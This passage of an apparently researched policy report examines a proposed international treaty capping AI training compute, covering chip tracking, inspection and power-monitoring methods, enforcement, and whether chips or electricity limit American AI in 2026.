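Monitoring would start at the factories that make the memory and processor dies and follow each chip through packaging and assembly to a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement.

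Treaty members could normally sell AI chips to one another. Chipmaking tools would face a stricter rule, because a country could use the treaty to equip its factories, then withdraw and keep producing chips for years. Every transfer of such a tool, even within one country, would need the consent of both the United States and China. The United States would keep its say over ASML's sales to SMIC, and China would gain a say over ASML's sales to Intel.

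Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking tools to countries outside the treaty. The United States and China would therefore jointly use against non-members the same lever that the first group wants to use against China.

Taiwan complicates any such plan because it is home to TSMC and Beijing claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for inspecting Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect the sites under an agreement that includes the United States.

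### How far AI chips resemble enriched uranium

The proposal borrows much of its design from nuclear treaties. Enriched uranium and AI chips are both physical goods that can be counted, locked up and withheld from sale, and both take large, specialised plants to produce. The NPT offers a similar bargain, in which countries accept inspections in return for access to the technology for peaceful uses.

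In some respects, chips are easier to control than uranium. Pakistan and North Korea both enriched uranium despite other countries' efforts to stop them, using centrifuges that a determined state can build. No other country has yet built an equivalent of ASML's EUV machines. Chips also go out of date within years, so a halt in production would gradually shrink the useful stock, while enriched uranium stays usable for longer than any treaty is likely to last.

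The comparison between chips and uranium fails because the dangerous quantity of chips changes. The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as the approximate amount from which a country could make one bomb, and physics largely fixes that amount. The number of chips needed to train a given model keeps falling, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its limit on chips or stop the research that reduces the number needed.

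Inspectors can also tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring it. Most power reactors use uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons generally use about 90 per cent. A GPU used to answer customers' questions is physically identical to one used to train a new model. Inspectors would have to find out what the owner was doing with the GPU, which is much harder than weighing and sampling uranium.

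Controls on uranium still limit a country after it has built its first bomb, because each additional bomb needs more uranium. Anyone who obtains a trained AI model, however, can copy it. Running a copy still takes chips, but far fewer than training the model, so chip controls are most effective before a dangerous model exists.

The NPT also let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the AI treaty would hold the United States and China to the same training limit as everyone else. That makes the AI treaty more like the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads, fewer than it had at the time.

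The NPT has 191 members and has probably kept some states from building nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built bombs, and North Korea joined and then left. Most people would call that record a partial success, but Scher and colleagues would consider a similar record for AI a failure, because they think a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

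### Whether anyone could enforce it

Under the treaty, the response to a violation would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and go on to disrupting the country's AI projects if those failed. That threat is more believable against a small state than against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. The council's rules make the problem worse, because inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consent of both countries, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

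The draft treaty partly addresses this by letting Washington and Beijing each use its own intelligence services without the council's permission. Each could decide for itself whether the other was cheating and whether to stay in the treaty. This is a check on cheating because neither would want to restart the race, but it works only if each would detect cheating early enough to catch up.

A country could also break the treaty openly, because it would still have its chips. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which could mean a country needed a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep them so that people could go on using existing AI, and argue that other countries could more easily disable chips kept at a few known sites. On the assumptions above, a one-gigawatt site could do a run a thousand times over the limit in about three weeks. Other governments would have to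 notice, agree on a response and act within that time.

### Who would bear the cost and hold the power

The treaty would burden each country differently. The United States, whose companies own most of the chips, would give up its lead in AI. China would accept limits on chip research and toolmaking while still behind in both. If the treaty collapsed, the United States would restart with about five times China's computing power, going by the 2025 shares. China therefore has reason to fear an American withdrawal, even if both sides comply until then.

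A cap on chip production would reduce the income of TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML, but Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have no seat on the first council. India has long refused to join the NPT because it sees the treaty as discriminatory, and it could object to this one for the same reason. The draft lets the council add members and offers countries that join access to chips and AI services. That is poor compensation for a country with a large chip industry, which already has both.

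The treaty would also give governments powers they could abuse. Officials would know where nearly all the world's powerful chips were, read the code and data for monitored training runs, and keep track of AI researchers. They might be able to switch chips off remotely. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and shared control between countries as safeguards.

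That reply is strong if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. It is weaker for someone who expects slower progress, since the surveillance would be certain and the danger speculative. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' arguments also count against the council. If authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, sharing control with Beijing carries a risk that a coalition of democracies would avoid.

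### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Washington is trying to deny a rival rather than limit everyone. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

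Beijing wants a larger role in setting international rules and has proposed its own Global AI Governance Initiative and a World AI Cooperation Organization. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply of chips.

The United States and China cooperate on a few risks. They agreed in September on an AI dialogue and incident channel, and they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet by November. Bessent expected the two sides to use it to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

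According to Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how that would work.

None of these agreements requires either country to count or declare a chip. They come closest to the first stage of the path Scher and colleagues propose, which starts with confidence-building and openness and adds limits on chips and training only later. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

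## Which inputs inspectors can check

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want evidence that the other was complying. Outside inspectors would want to know whether a computing site exists, how much compute it holds and what its chips are doing. Checking the five inputs would help mostly with the first two questions.

| Input | Does a site exist? | How much compute is there? | What is it doing? |
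|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Sales records show who bought chips, but often not where they are | The best evidence, from a count and the chip model | Little, without access to the chips or the code |
| Lithography tools | No help | A loose ceiling on how many chips a country can make | No help |
| HBM | No help | A cross-check on how many AI chips factories have made | No help |
| Power | Yes for large sites, and for some small ones with the utility's records | A rough figure, if the chip model is known | Perhaps whether it is training a model, from a fast meter on site |
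| Cooling | Yes for large sites, from satellite images | A rough figure, if the chip model is known | Only whether it is running |

### Following chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors should follow chips instead of searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most with no AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes following chips, with random checks from manufacture to destruction. People who own only a few chips could be exempt.

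Tracking would start at the factory, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Every company that handles a chip would document the transfer, and inspectors would visit the final owner's site to check the registry entry.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an owner declares 100,000 chips and 1 per cent are missing, each randomly chosen chip has a 99 per cent chance of being there, so a sample of 299 has a 5 per cent chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of including no missing chips. If 5 per cent are missing, 59 checks give the same assurance. The required sample hardly grows with the size of the site, so inspectors could check a very large data centre in a few days.

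Between visits, cameras could watch the racks, and both sides could monitor the gates that equipment passes through, as Washington and Moscow did at missile factories under the START treaty.

Checking a sample of declared chips can reveal that some are missing, but it cannot find undeclared chips. Inspectors also have to confirm that the chips are genuine, not dummies like the servers allegedly used in the Super Micro case. Scher and Thiergart consider ordinary serial numbers too easy to fake and would prefer a secret key inside each chip.

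Registering chips already in use would be harder than tracking new ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figures to show how much can be learned from public records. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78 per cent) to the companies that own them. But it had identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent, partly because it was looking only for the largest sites.

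That leaves about 4.5 million chips without a named owner, of which Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace most of these chips, leaving roughly a million unexplained. A million H100s would draw about 1.75 gigawatts by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, so the unexplained chips are very unlikely to be in one secret place. Most of them probably belong to universities and smaller companies that have had no reason to publish what they own.

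### Tool and memory records

Lithography tools are the easiest of the five inputs to list, because there are few of them and ASML's staff install each EUV machine. ASML also services many immersion machines and records where each one is and whether it still runs. A government could therefore learn a lot about Chinese factories from one Dutch company, without sending anyone to China.

ASML's records have gaps, because some Chinese factories use independent engineers and the records never included machines made by Aishengna. The servicing ban in the MATCH Act would create a much bigger gap. If ASML's engineers stopped visiting, Western governments would lose their best information on where the machines are and how well they work.

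Inspectors would learn little about how much AI compute a country has from even a perfect list of its chipmaking tools. AI chips took only about a tenth of the world's advanced wafers in 2025, so if inspectors assumed every machine was printing them, their estimate would be about ten times too high. The list is more useful for ruling out secret chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can secretly build a factory for leading AI chips today. They expect this to change slowly, and think a secret factory would still be easier to find than the computing sites it supplied.

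Inspectors can use memory shipments to check the chip count. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron know how many HBM stacks they sent to each packaging plant, and each model of AI chip uses a fixed number. Suppose a plant received 8 million HBM4 stacks and declared 950,000 Rubin GPUs, with eight stacks each. Those GPUs would account for 7.6 million stacks, leaving enough for 50,000 more. The extra GPUs would draw about 195 MW, or 3.9 kW each, by Foxconn's figure.

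The plant might explain the difference by saying that 5 per cent of its packages failed, which is a believable rate. Inspectors would therefore have to see the broken packages or keep their own count on the production line. The method also depends on complete records. Beijing would have to open CXMT's books to inspectors, and the roughly 13 million stacks that China imported before the ban would need a separate declaration.

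### Substations, heat and electricity bills

Satellites can photograph a site's substation without anyone's permission. The number and size of the transformers put an upper limit on the power the site can take from the grid, but that limit can be well above what the site needs. A one-gigawatt site with four 300 MVA transformers and a spare has 1,500 MVA of transformer capacity, over 40 per cent more than it needs. The limit also excludes power generated on site.

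Thermal images can indicate whether a site is running. Most buildings warm up and cool down with the working day, while a data centre gives off heat around the clock. Neither kind of image can show whether a data centre is used for AI.

To estimate a site's compute from its power, an analyst has to know which chips it uses. Epoch AI expects the computing equipment at Google's Omaha site to grow from 237 MW in September 2026 to 395 MW in late 2028, an increase of two-thirds. Over the same period, it expects the site's compute to grow about 4.5-fold, from the equivalent of 199,000 H100s to 904,000, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

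Utility records can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) studied groups of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kW, the same as 20 American homes, so they would stand out on a household's bill.

Sites that run AI chips nonstop would also stand out among businesses by their load factor, which is a customer's average demand divided by its peak. A typical business, busy by day and closed at night, has a load factor of around 0.5, while AI chips that never stop have one close to 1. Parshall found only six buildings with a typical load factor above 0.9 among 796 measured buildings that average more than 50 kW. If that sample were representative, about 3,700 of the 492,000 American buildings of that size would need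 a closer look. A national model of building energy use suggests fewer than ten, so the true number is very uncertain, but inspectors could check either number.

Utilities already do this kind of work. Sacramento's flagged homes that averaged more than 3.8 kW and passed the lists to police looking for cannabis growers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has challenged the practice in court. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kW each. The utility cut the theft by more than 80 per cent by comparing the electricity entering each line with the total on customers' meters. That method finds only stolen electricity, so evidence about a paying customer has to come from the size and pattern of the demand.

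### The odds of finding an undeclared site

The best published threshold for detecting data centres by satellite is about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten take it from a test of a computer program that tried to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample was small, and none of the owners was trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten say an owner who was trying might keep a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s secret, though the upper end would be difficult. But intelligence agencies can probably do better than a program working from public images.

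Ten thousand H100s running at half speed would reach 10²⁴ operations, the level the draft treaty bans, in a little over a day. Inspectors therefore could not enforce that limit with satellites alone.

Parshall's estimates cover smaller sites. He assumes that a secret developer has spread one training run over many of them and that meter readings have not revealed any, so inspectors have to visit candidate buildings at random. The table shows how many visits a year would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years.

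| Size of the training run | Sites of 16 chips | Sites of 128 chips | Sites of 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 24,100 | 8,200 | 330 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2,650 | 1,630 | 330 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 270 | 180 | 80 |

Bigger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 131 sites of 16 chips, and Parshall counts about 235,000 places in the United States that could house one. If inspectors visit *n* of these places, the chance of missing every site is (1 − *n*/235,000)¹³¹. That chance falls to 5 per cent after about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year for two years, compared with the roughly 30,000 inspections the American workplace-safety agency makes each year.

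By the same formula, inspectors would have to make more than 90,000 visits a year at the treaty's own limit of 10²⁴ operations, because a run of that size needs only one or two sites of 16 chips. Without better leads, random inspections could not enforce the limit that Scher and colleagues chose.

Parshall's other assumptions mostly favour the inspectors:

- The figures are for the American grid, and he leaves out sites that make their own electricity.
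- Every visit to the right building finds the chips. If only half did, the number of visits would double for runs spread over many sites.
- The two-year window assumes that an agreement has already slowed progress in chips and training methods. At today's pace, a run is worth starting only if it can finish in about four and a half months. Inspectors would have less time, though the developer would need about five times as many chips.

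Under his most pessimistic assumptions about where small sites could be, the number of visits rises to about 40,000 a year for 10²⁵ operations, 6,700 for 10²⁶ and 800 for 10²⁷.

The largest assumption is that nobody has falsified the electricity data. Parshall considers private developers in a country whose government wants to catch them. If a government ran the secret site itself, it could also control the utility's records, and foreign inspectors would be relying on figures from the government they were investigating. Grid records are therefore good evidence when a government polices its own companies, but much weaker evidence when the United States and China inspect each other.

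Verification may depend on how well inspectors can find undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues reason that a government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the weakest part is the search for undeclared sites, and that it gets weaker as dangerous training takes less compute. Tracking new chips from the factory helps because it stops the stock of hidden chips from growing.

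### Finding out what a site is doing

Power readings can help inspectors detect AI training. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging results, which draws less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that looks for this rhythm in readings from a single facility-wide meter. It flagged at least 96 per cent of training runs in five-minute recordings when the operator did nothing to disguise them.

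It also raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of the recordings from sites that were only answering users' questions. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so such a site would set off about three false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to judge a longer stretch of readings together, which Kimpson and colleagues show can cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent per run.

The result needs testing on a real data centre, because all the power readings came from a simulation. The software detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set it off. The meter must take a reading at least twice a second, but ordinary business meters record only every 15 minutes or every hour. Utility records are therefore too coarse, and somebody would have to install a suitable meter at the site.

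A different approach is to make the owner account for the chips' time. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The owner declares how the chips spent those hours, and inspectors check whether the declared work plus idle time adds up to the total. Sensors that record power use could show whether chips declared idle were busy.

The accounts would have to be accurate, because an error of 4 per cent could hide a banned run. At half speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours, which is 4 per cent of that month's chip-hours.

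Inspectors could test a declaration by repeating part of the work. The owner would save copies of the model during training, and inspectors would rerun a randomly chosen stretch to see whether they get the same result. The rerun requires the owner's code and data, so both governments would have to be confident that the computers used wouldn't leak them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that building a data centre that meets this requirement could take one to six years.

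One proposal is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Inspectors would confirm that chips sit in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, because text requires little data, but it would struggle to exchange the much larger amounts that joint training with other groups requires. Inspectors would not have to see any code. However, better methods for training over slow connections could defeat the limit, and it would also hamper permitted work with images and video.

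None of these methods detects research into more efficient training methods, which the draft treaty would also restrict. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible checks on such research, which target secret projects, declared organisations and declared chips.

### What is ready now

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each method would take to design and put in place. They rate a method "high" if it faces no major technical problem, and "medium" if it needs an advance that fewer than 200 experts could probably make in a year.

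| Method | Rating | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspecting chip factories | High | Under 1 year |
| Visual and infrared satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre gates | High | Under 2 years |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years |
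| Sensors for power and network traffic | High | 1–3 years |
| Tracking chipmaking components, including EUV machines | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Chips that prove their location by timed signals | High | 2–4 years |
| Rerunning declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure devices that monitor or restrict each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

Most of these figures are low-confidence estimates. The estimates also assume political support on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and no government shows anything like that for AI today. The estimate for counting chips probably needs lengthening, because it dates from when the world had a few million powerful AI chips, and there are now about 20 million. The estimate for component tracking may be too long for EUV machines, since it also covers raw materials and clean-room parts.

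Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and reached a similar view of the technology. They describe six layers of checks, any of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Three rely on equipment: security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power. They expect that a determined government could get around all three until engineers have done much more work on them.

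Replacing chips that lack secure features would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times as many AI chips.

The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, and arms inspectors already conduct interviews. These methods can help with all three questions, including what a site is doing, but nobody can say how well they would work. Their success would depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

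Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector inside the building can count chips, trace cables and install a power meter without waiting for a new generation of chips. Governments would find such inspections hardest to accept at military sites, and Scher and Thiergart advise them not to put AI data centres there.

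## Whether chips or electricity limit AI today

International control works best on the input in shortest supply, and American companies disagree about whether that is now chips or electricity. The scarcest input differs between countries, and in the United States it has changed since 2025.

### The American chip shortage

CNAS dates the American change to early 2026. Before that, the usual limit was power for data centres. In March 2025, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* described large cloud companies that could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar complaint late that year, but he was short of finished buildings with power, a shortage that involves construction as well as electricity.

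By early 2026 the complaints were mostly about chips. TSMC's chief executive said in January that his customers had told him to fix the silicon shortage and ignore everything else. Sam Altman of OpenAI named chips as the constraint in February. The company's chief operating officer named memory in March, adding that the constraint had been power in the past.

Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. CNAS reports that TSMC ran its 3 nm lines at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 and at around 100 per cent or more from late 2025, partly by putting off maintenance. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million because of a packaging shortage. Meta decided to keep older data centres running longer because it could not buy servers fast enough.

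Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. SK Hynix's chief executive has said it could last until 2030, while TSMC's chief executive expects its chip supply to catch up with demand in 2027. Chipmakers profit when buyers expect a shortage, and CNAS wants tighter export controls, which are easier to defend when chips are scarce. But Google, Amazon and Meta, which gain nothing from paying more, also reported shortages.

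### What money can buy

In a December 2025 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page, researchers argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think because electricity is a small share of AI's cost, so buyers can pay more to get it faster. According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices, and its owner can rent it out for more than $15,000.

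A one-gigawatt site with 570,000 H100s would therefore spend about $0.6 billion a year on electricity, and paying triple would add $1.2 billion. At $2 an hour per chip, the site would earn about $2.5 billion a quarter, so opening seven weeks sooner would cover the extra cost for a year. *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, put the revenue lost from a quarter's delay at about $10 billion per gigawatt. Huang had a reason to estimate high because Nvidia sells the chips, but even a loss of $2.5 billion would exceed the extra cost of electricity for a year.

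Some companies do pay to get power sooner. xAI's Memphis site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). In Mississippi, it has since added eight generators converted from aircraft engines. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that developers in the United States and Europe are planning their own gas plants for the same reason.

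Smaller cloud companies are less able to pay more for power. Epoch AI warns that a rise of 10 to 20 per cent in total costs could make some of their projects unviable, and tripling the price of power would add about 13 per cent to the cost of renting an H100.

### Queues and permits

Getting permission to connect to the grid is harder than buying electricity. Morgan Stanley estimates that the wait for a grid connection is five to seven years in some American regions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*).

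The queue for grid connections exaggerates demand. In August 2026 the Texas governor's office counted more than 474 gigawatts of connection requests, about 90 per cent of them for data centres. Those data centres would need around 427 gigawatts, five times the highest demand the Texas grid had ever met by 2024. At Foxconn's figure of $47 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $20 trillion, or about 25 years of spending by the six largest cloud companies at their 2026 rate. Most of the requests must be speculative, or duplicates from developers applying in several locations.

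Delays at particular sites are better evidence. New Mexico regulators blocked a gas pipeline for a large data centre, and in September Oracle told the developer that it would postpone its payments if the site was not running on time in 2028. Oracle's 1.3-gigawatt site in Wisconsin may not get full power until October 2028 or the following spring, according to Li Jia's *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”*. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's DRI research institute, says that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts planned for 2026 is at risk of delay or cancellation because of a lack of power equipment.

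Local opposition makes the delays worse, and it grows faster than the size of the project. A company that pays more for turbines still needs zoning approval. Texas has ordered an audit of every data-centre project in its queue. New York sets its threshold for large projects at 50 megawatts, and Maine has proposed one at 20.

Even so, by one count that Xinhua cites, American data centres with 69.6 gigawatts of demand are under construction, compared with 49.2 gigawatts in operation. Filling the new ones with Rubin GPUs would take about 18 million, nearly as many as all the leading AI chips that now exist. Many of the new data centres are for ordinary computing, but if developers finished even half on time, they would need a lot of chips.

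### How Morgan Stanley gets its shortfall

The most quoted forecast of an American power shortage comes from the bank Morgan Stanley, which has revised it several times. The 2025 figures are from two Investing.com reports, *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* and *Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap* (2025). The February figures are from the bank's own page, *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026), and the later ones are from press accounts of its notes to clients.

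| Date of forecast | US demand by 2028 | Shortfall before on-site power and other fixes | Shortfall after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | not reported | 44 GW | about 13 GW |
| December 2025 | not reported | 47 GW | not reported |
| February 2026 | 74 GW | 49 GW | not reported |
| August 2026 | not reported | 38 GW | not reported |
| Autumn 2026 | 97 GW | 70 GW | 32–33 GW |

The bank uses forecasts of chip sales to estimate how much power the chips will need, then subtracts the power that developers can expect to get to find the initial shortfall. Its fixes include 19 gigawatts of on-site gas turbines and engines and 6 gigawatts of fuel cells. Nuclear plants and converted cryptocurrency mines would have to supply about 12 gigawatts more to reach the bank's final shortfall figure.

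Between February and the autumn, the bank's forecast of demand rose by 23 gigawatts and its forecast of the shortfall by 21. Its outlook for the grid had hardly changed, and the forecasts rose because it expected more chips. It raised the figure from 44 to 47 gigawatts in December for the same reason, after increasing its estimates of Nvidia's sales. The August figure does not fit this pattern, and Lichtenberg does not explain why.

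The forecast therefore depends on chipmakers delivering as many chips as the bank expects. The final shortfall is about 34 per cent of demand, so it would disappear if American sites received a third fewer. Other forecasts are at least that uncertain. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* compares three that he considers credible, including one from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that puts American data centres' electricity use in 2028 at 325 to 580 terawatt-hours. The lab works from equipment shipments, while others start from announced projects, many of which developers will never build.

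Morgan Stanley has money at stake. Its February page quotes one of its own investment bankers on how much borrowing the build-out will need, and its December note named companies whose shares should gain from the shortage. It also has reason not to frighten investors in AI. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026) reports that in November, after AI shares fell, the bank called the drop excessive and said that about five gigawatts of capacity would arrive in 2029 instead of 2028. The same article reports the bank's estimate of a 72-gigawatt shortfall in 2029.

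AI companies' warnings about power need the same careful reading. Anthropic forecast in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, while it was asking the government to speed up energy projects. Its 2026 share-offering prospectus lists access to power as a major business risk, according to Xinhua. Companies list almost any risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over what they leave out. The listing therefore shows that Anthropic worries about power, but not that power limits it now.

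### The chip sellers' complaint

Li Jia reports that by the autumn of 2026 both Nvidia's Huang and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had called power harder to arrange than chips or memory. Huang said in September that Nvidia tracks every gigawatt of land, power and buildings in the world, according to The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*.

Nvidia had reasons to emphasize power. Morgan Stanley thinks Nvidia's GPUs do more work per gigawatt than competing custom chips, so customers who are short of electricity should prefer them. Nvidia also has its own data-centre and energy deals, and *The energy fallout of Nvidia's CEO shakeup* (Young and Boudreau, 2026) reports that these worried investors when Huang resigned. Tan's complaint is more persuasive because a power shortage would hurt custom chips most, and Broadcom helps design them, including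 Google's.

Chips were probably the tighter limit in the United States for most of 2026, and electricity has been catching up. The limit also varies by company, since one may have spare power but no chips while another has chips but no spare power. CNAS points out that a company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to build factories. If TSMC catches up with demand in 2027 and grid connections still take five years, electricity will be the main limit in the United States by 2028, unless memory stays as scarce as SK Hynix expects.

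### China

China's position is much clearer, because it has power and lacks chips. It added 355 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2023, compared with 29 in the United States, according to figures from the think tank Ember cited by the technology writer Azeem Azhar. Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated output. Even at 15 per cent of rated output, that year's additions would supply an average of about 53 gigawatts.

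Huawei's chips need little electricity in total. If the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects for 2026 drew 2 kW each, including cooling, they would use 3 gigawatts. More electricity would not give Chinese developers more compute, because memory and processors limit how many Ascends Huawei can make.

### The Gulf and the Hormuz crisis

The Gulf states have energy and money, but they need American licences for Nvidia's best chips. At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. This cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70 per cent.

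The chip factories were less exposed than they looked. Taiwan and South Korea get 30 to 40 per cent of their electricity from gas, but TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, under 3 per cent of its revenue. Epoch AI calculated in April that power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten production. The Gulf also supplies about a third of the world's helium, which factories use to cool wafers, and Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid other buyers for the remaining supply. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) gave a more pessimistic account of these industrial inputs. Epoch AI described its assessment as tentative, but Nvidia's later sales were consistent with it.

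American gas prices hardly moved during the Iran war, because the country's export terminals were already full and foreign buyers could not bid for more of its gas. However, The Star's *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* (2026) argued that American cloud companies were exposed because natural gas provides about 40 per cent of their data centres' power. Planned data centres in Europe and Asia were at greater risk than American ones, because their owners had not yet spent the money and could still cancel.

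The Gulf's own plans suffered more directly. Iran struck Amazon and Oracle data centres in the region, and its Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI, due to start at over one gigawatt and grow to five. Epoch AI thought lost investment could matter more than lost buildings, since Gulf investors had reportedly committed up to $300 billion to AI and depend on oil exports. The Information described a less direct threat to investment, in which higher oil prices raise inflation and then the interest rates that data-centre builders pay.

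The Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* argues that the war could have the opposite effect. Asian economies learned how much they depend on Gulf fuel, which could make building data centres beside the fuel more attractive than shipping it. Attacks had also not caused power cuts long enough to end the Gulf's advantage in cheap electricity. For now, safety concerns and the need for American permission limit the Gulf's AI plans more than electricity does.

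### What would settle the American dispute

The two explanations predict different things, and some of them are measurable.

| What to measure | If chips are the limit | If electricity is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold, compared with capacity switched on | Nearly all chips run within months of delivery | A growing stock of chips waits for power |
| Price of a chip by itself | Stays high | Falls, because buyers have nowhere to plug it in |
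| Price of an empty building with power | Moderate | Rises steeply |
| Older chips | Owners keep them running | Owners replace them to get more computing from the same power |

Rental prices are the easiest evidence to find, but they are easy to misread because they cover both the GPU and the electricity that runs it, so a shortage of either would raise them. An index for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from about $4.40 an hour in January 2026 to over $5.04 in mid-March. The resale price of a GPU, which doesn't include electricity, would distinguish a chip shortage from a power shortage.

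Demand for older chips suggests a chip shortage, at least early in the year. An owner short of power would want to replace H100s with more efficient Rubins, but customers were still signing long contracts for H100s.

Premiums for immediate power suggest instead that electricity is the limit. Companies that generate power with converted aircraft engines or portable generators pay much more than the grid charges for electricity, which makes sense only if they have chips ready or expect them soon. In the largest American grid, which runs from New Jersey to Illinois, the yearly auction that pays power stations to be available cost $14.7 billion in 2025, up from $2.2 billion the year before. That cost covers every customer in the region, however, so it shows that power is scarce there but not that it limits AI.

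The most direct comparison is between chips sold and capacity switched on, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to make. Epoch AI's figure of 30 gigawatts is the power that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need, and nobody has published a matching count of how many were running. The headline of Li Jia's article mentions racks that are installed but have no power, but the article doesn't give their number. Nvidia may know how many chips are running, if it tracks sites as closely as Huang claimed.

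## How control would change if electricity became the limit

If electricity becomes scarcer than chips in the United States, which could happen by 2028, withholding chips will stop affecting every buyer in the same way. A country's usable compute depends on whichever is smaller, the calculation its chips can do or the calculation its electricity can support:

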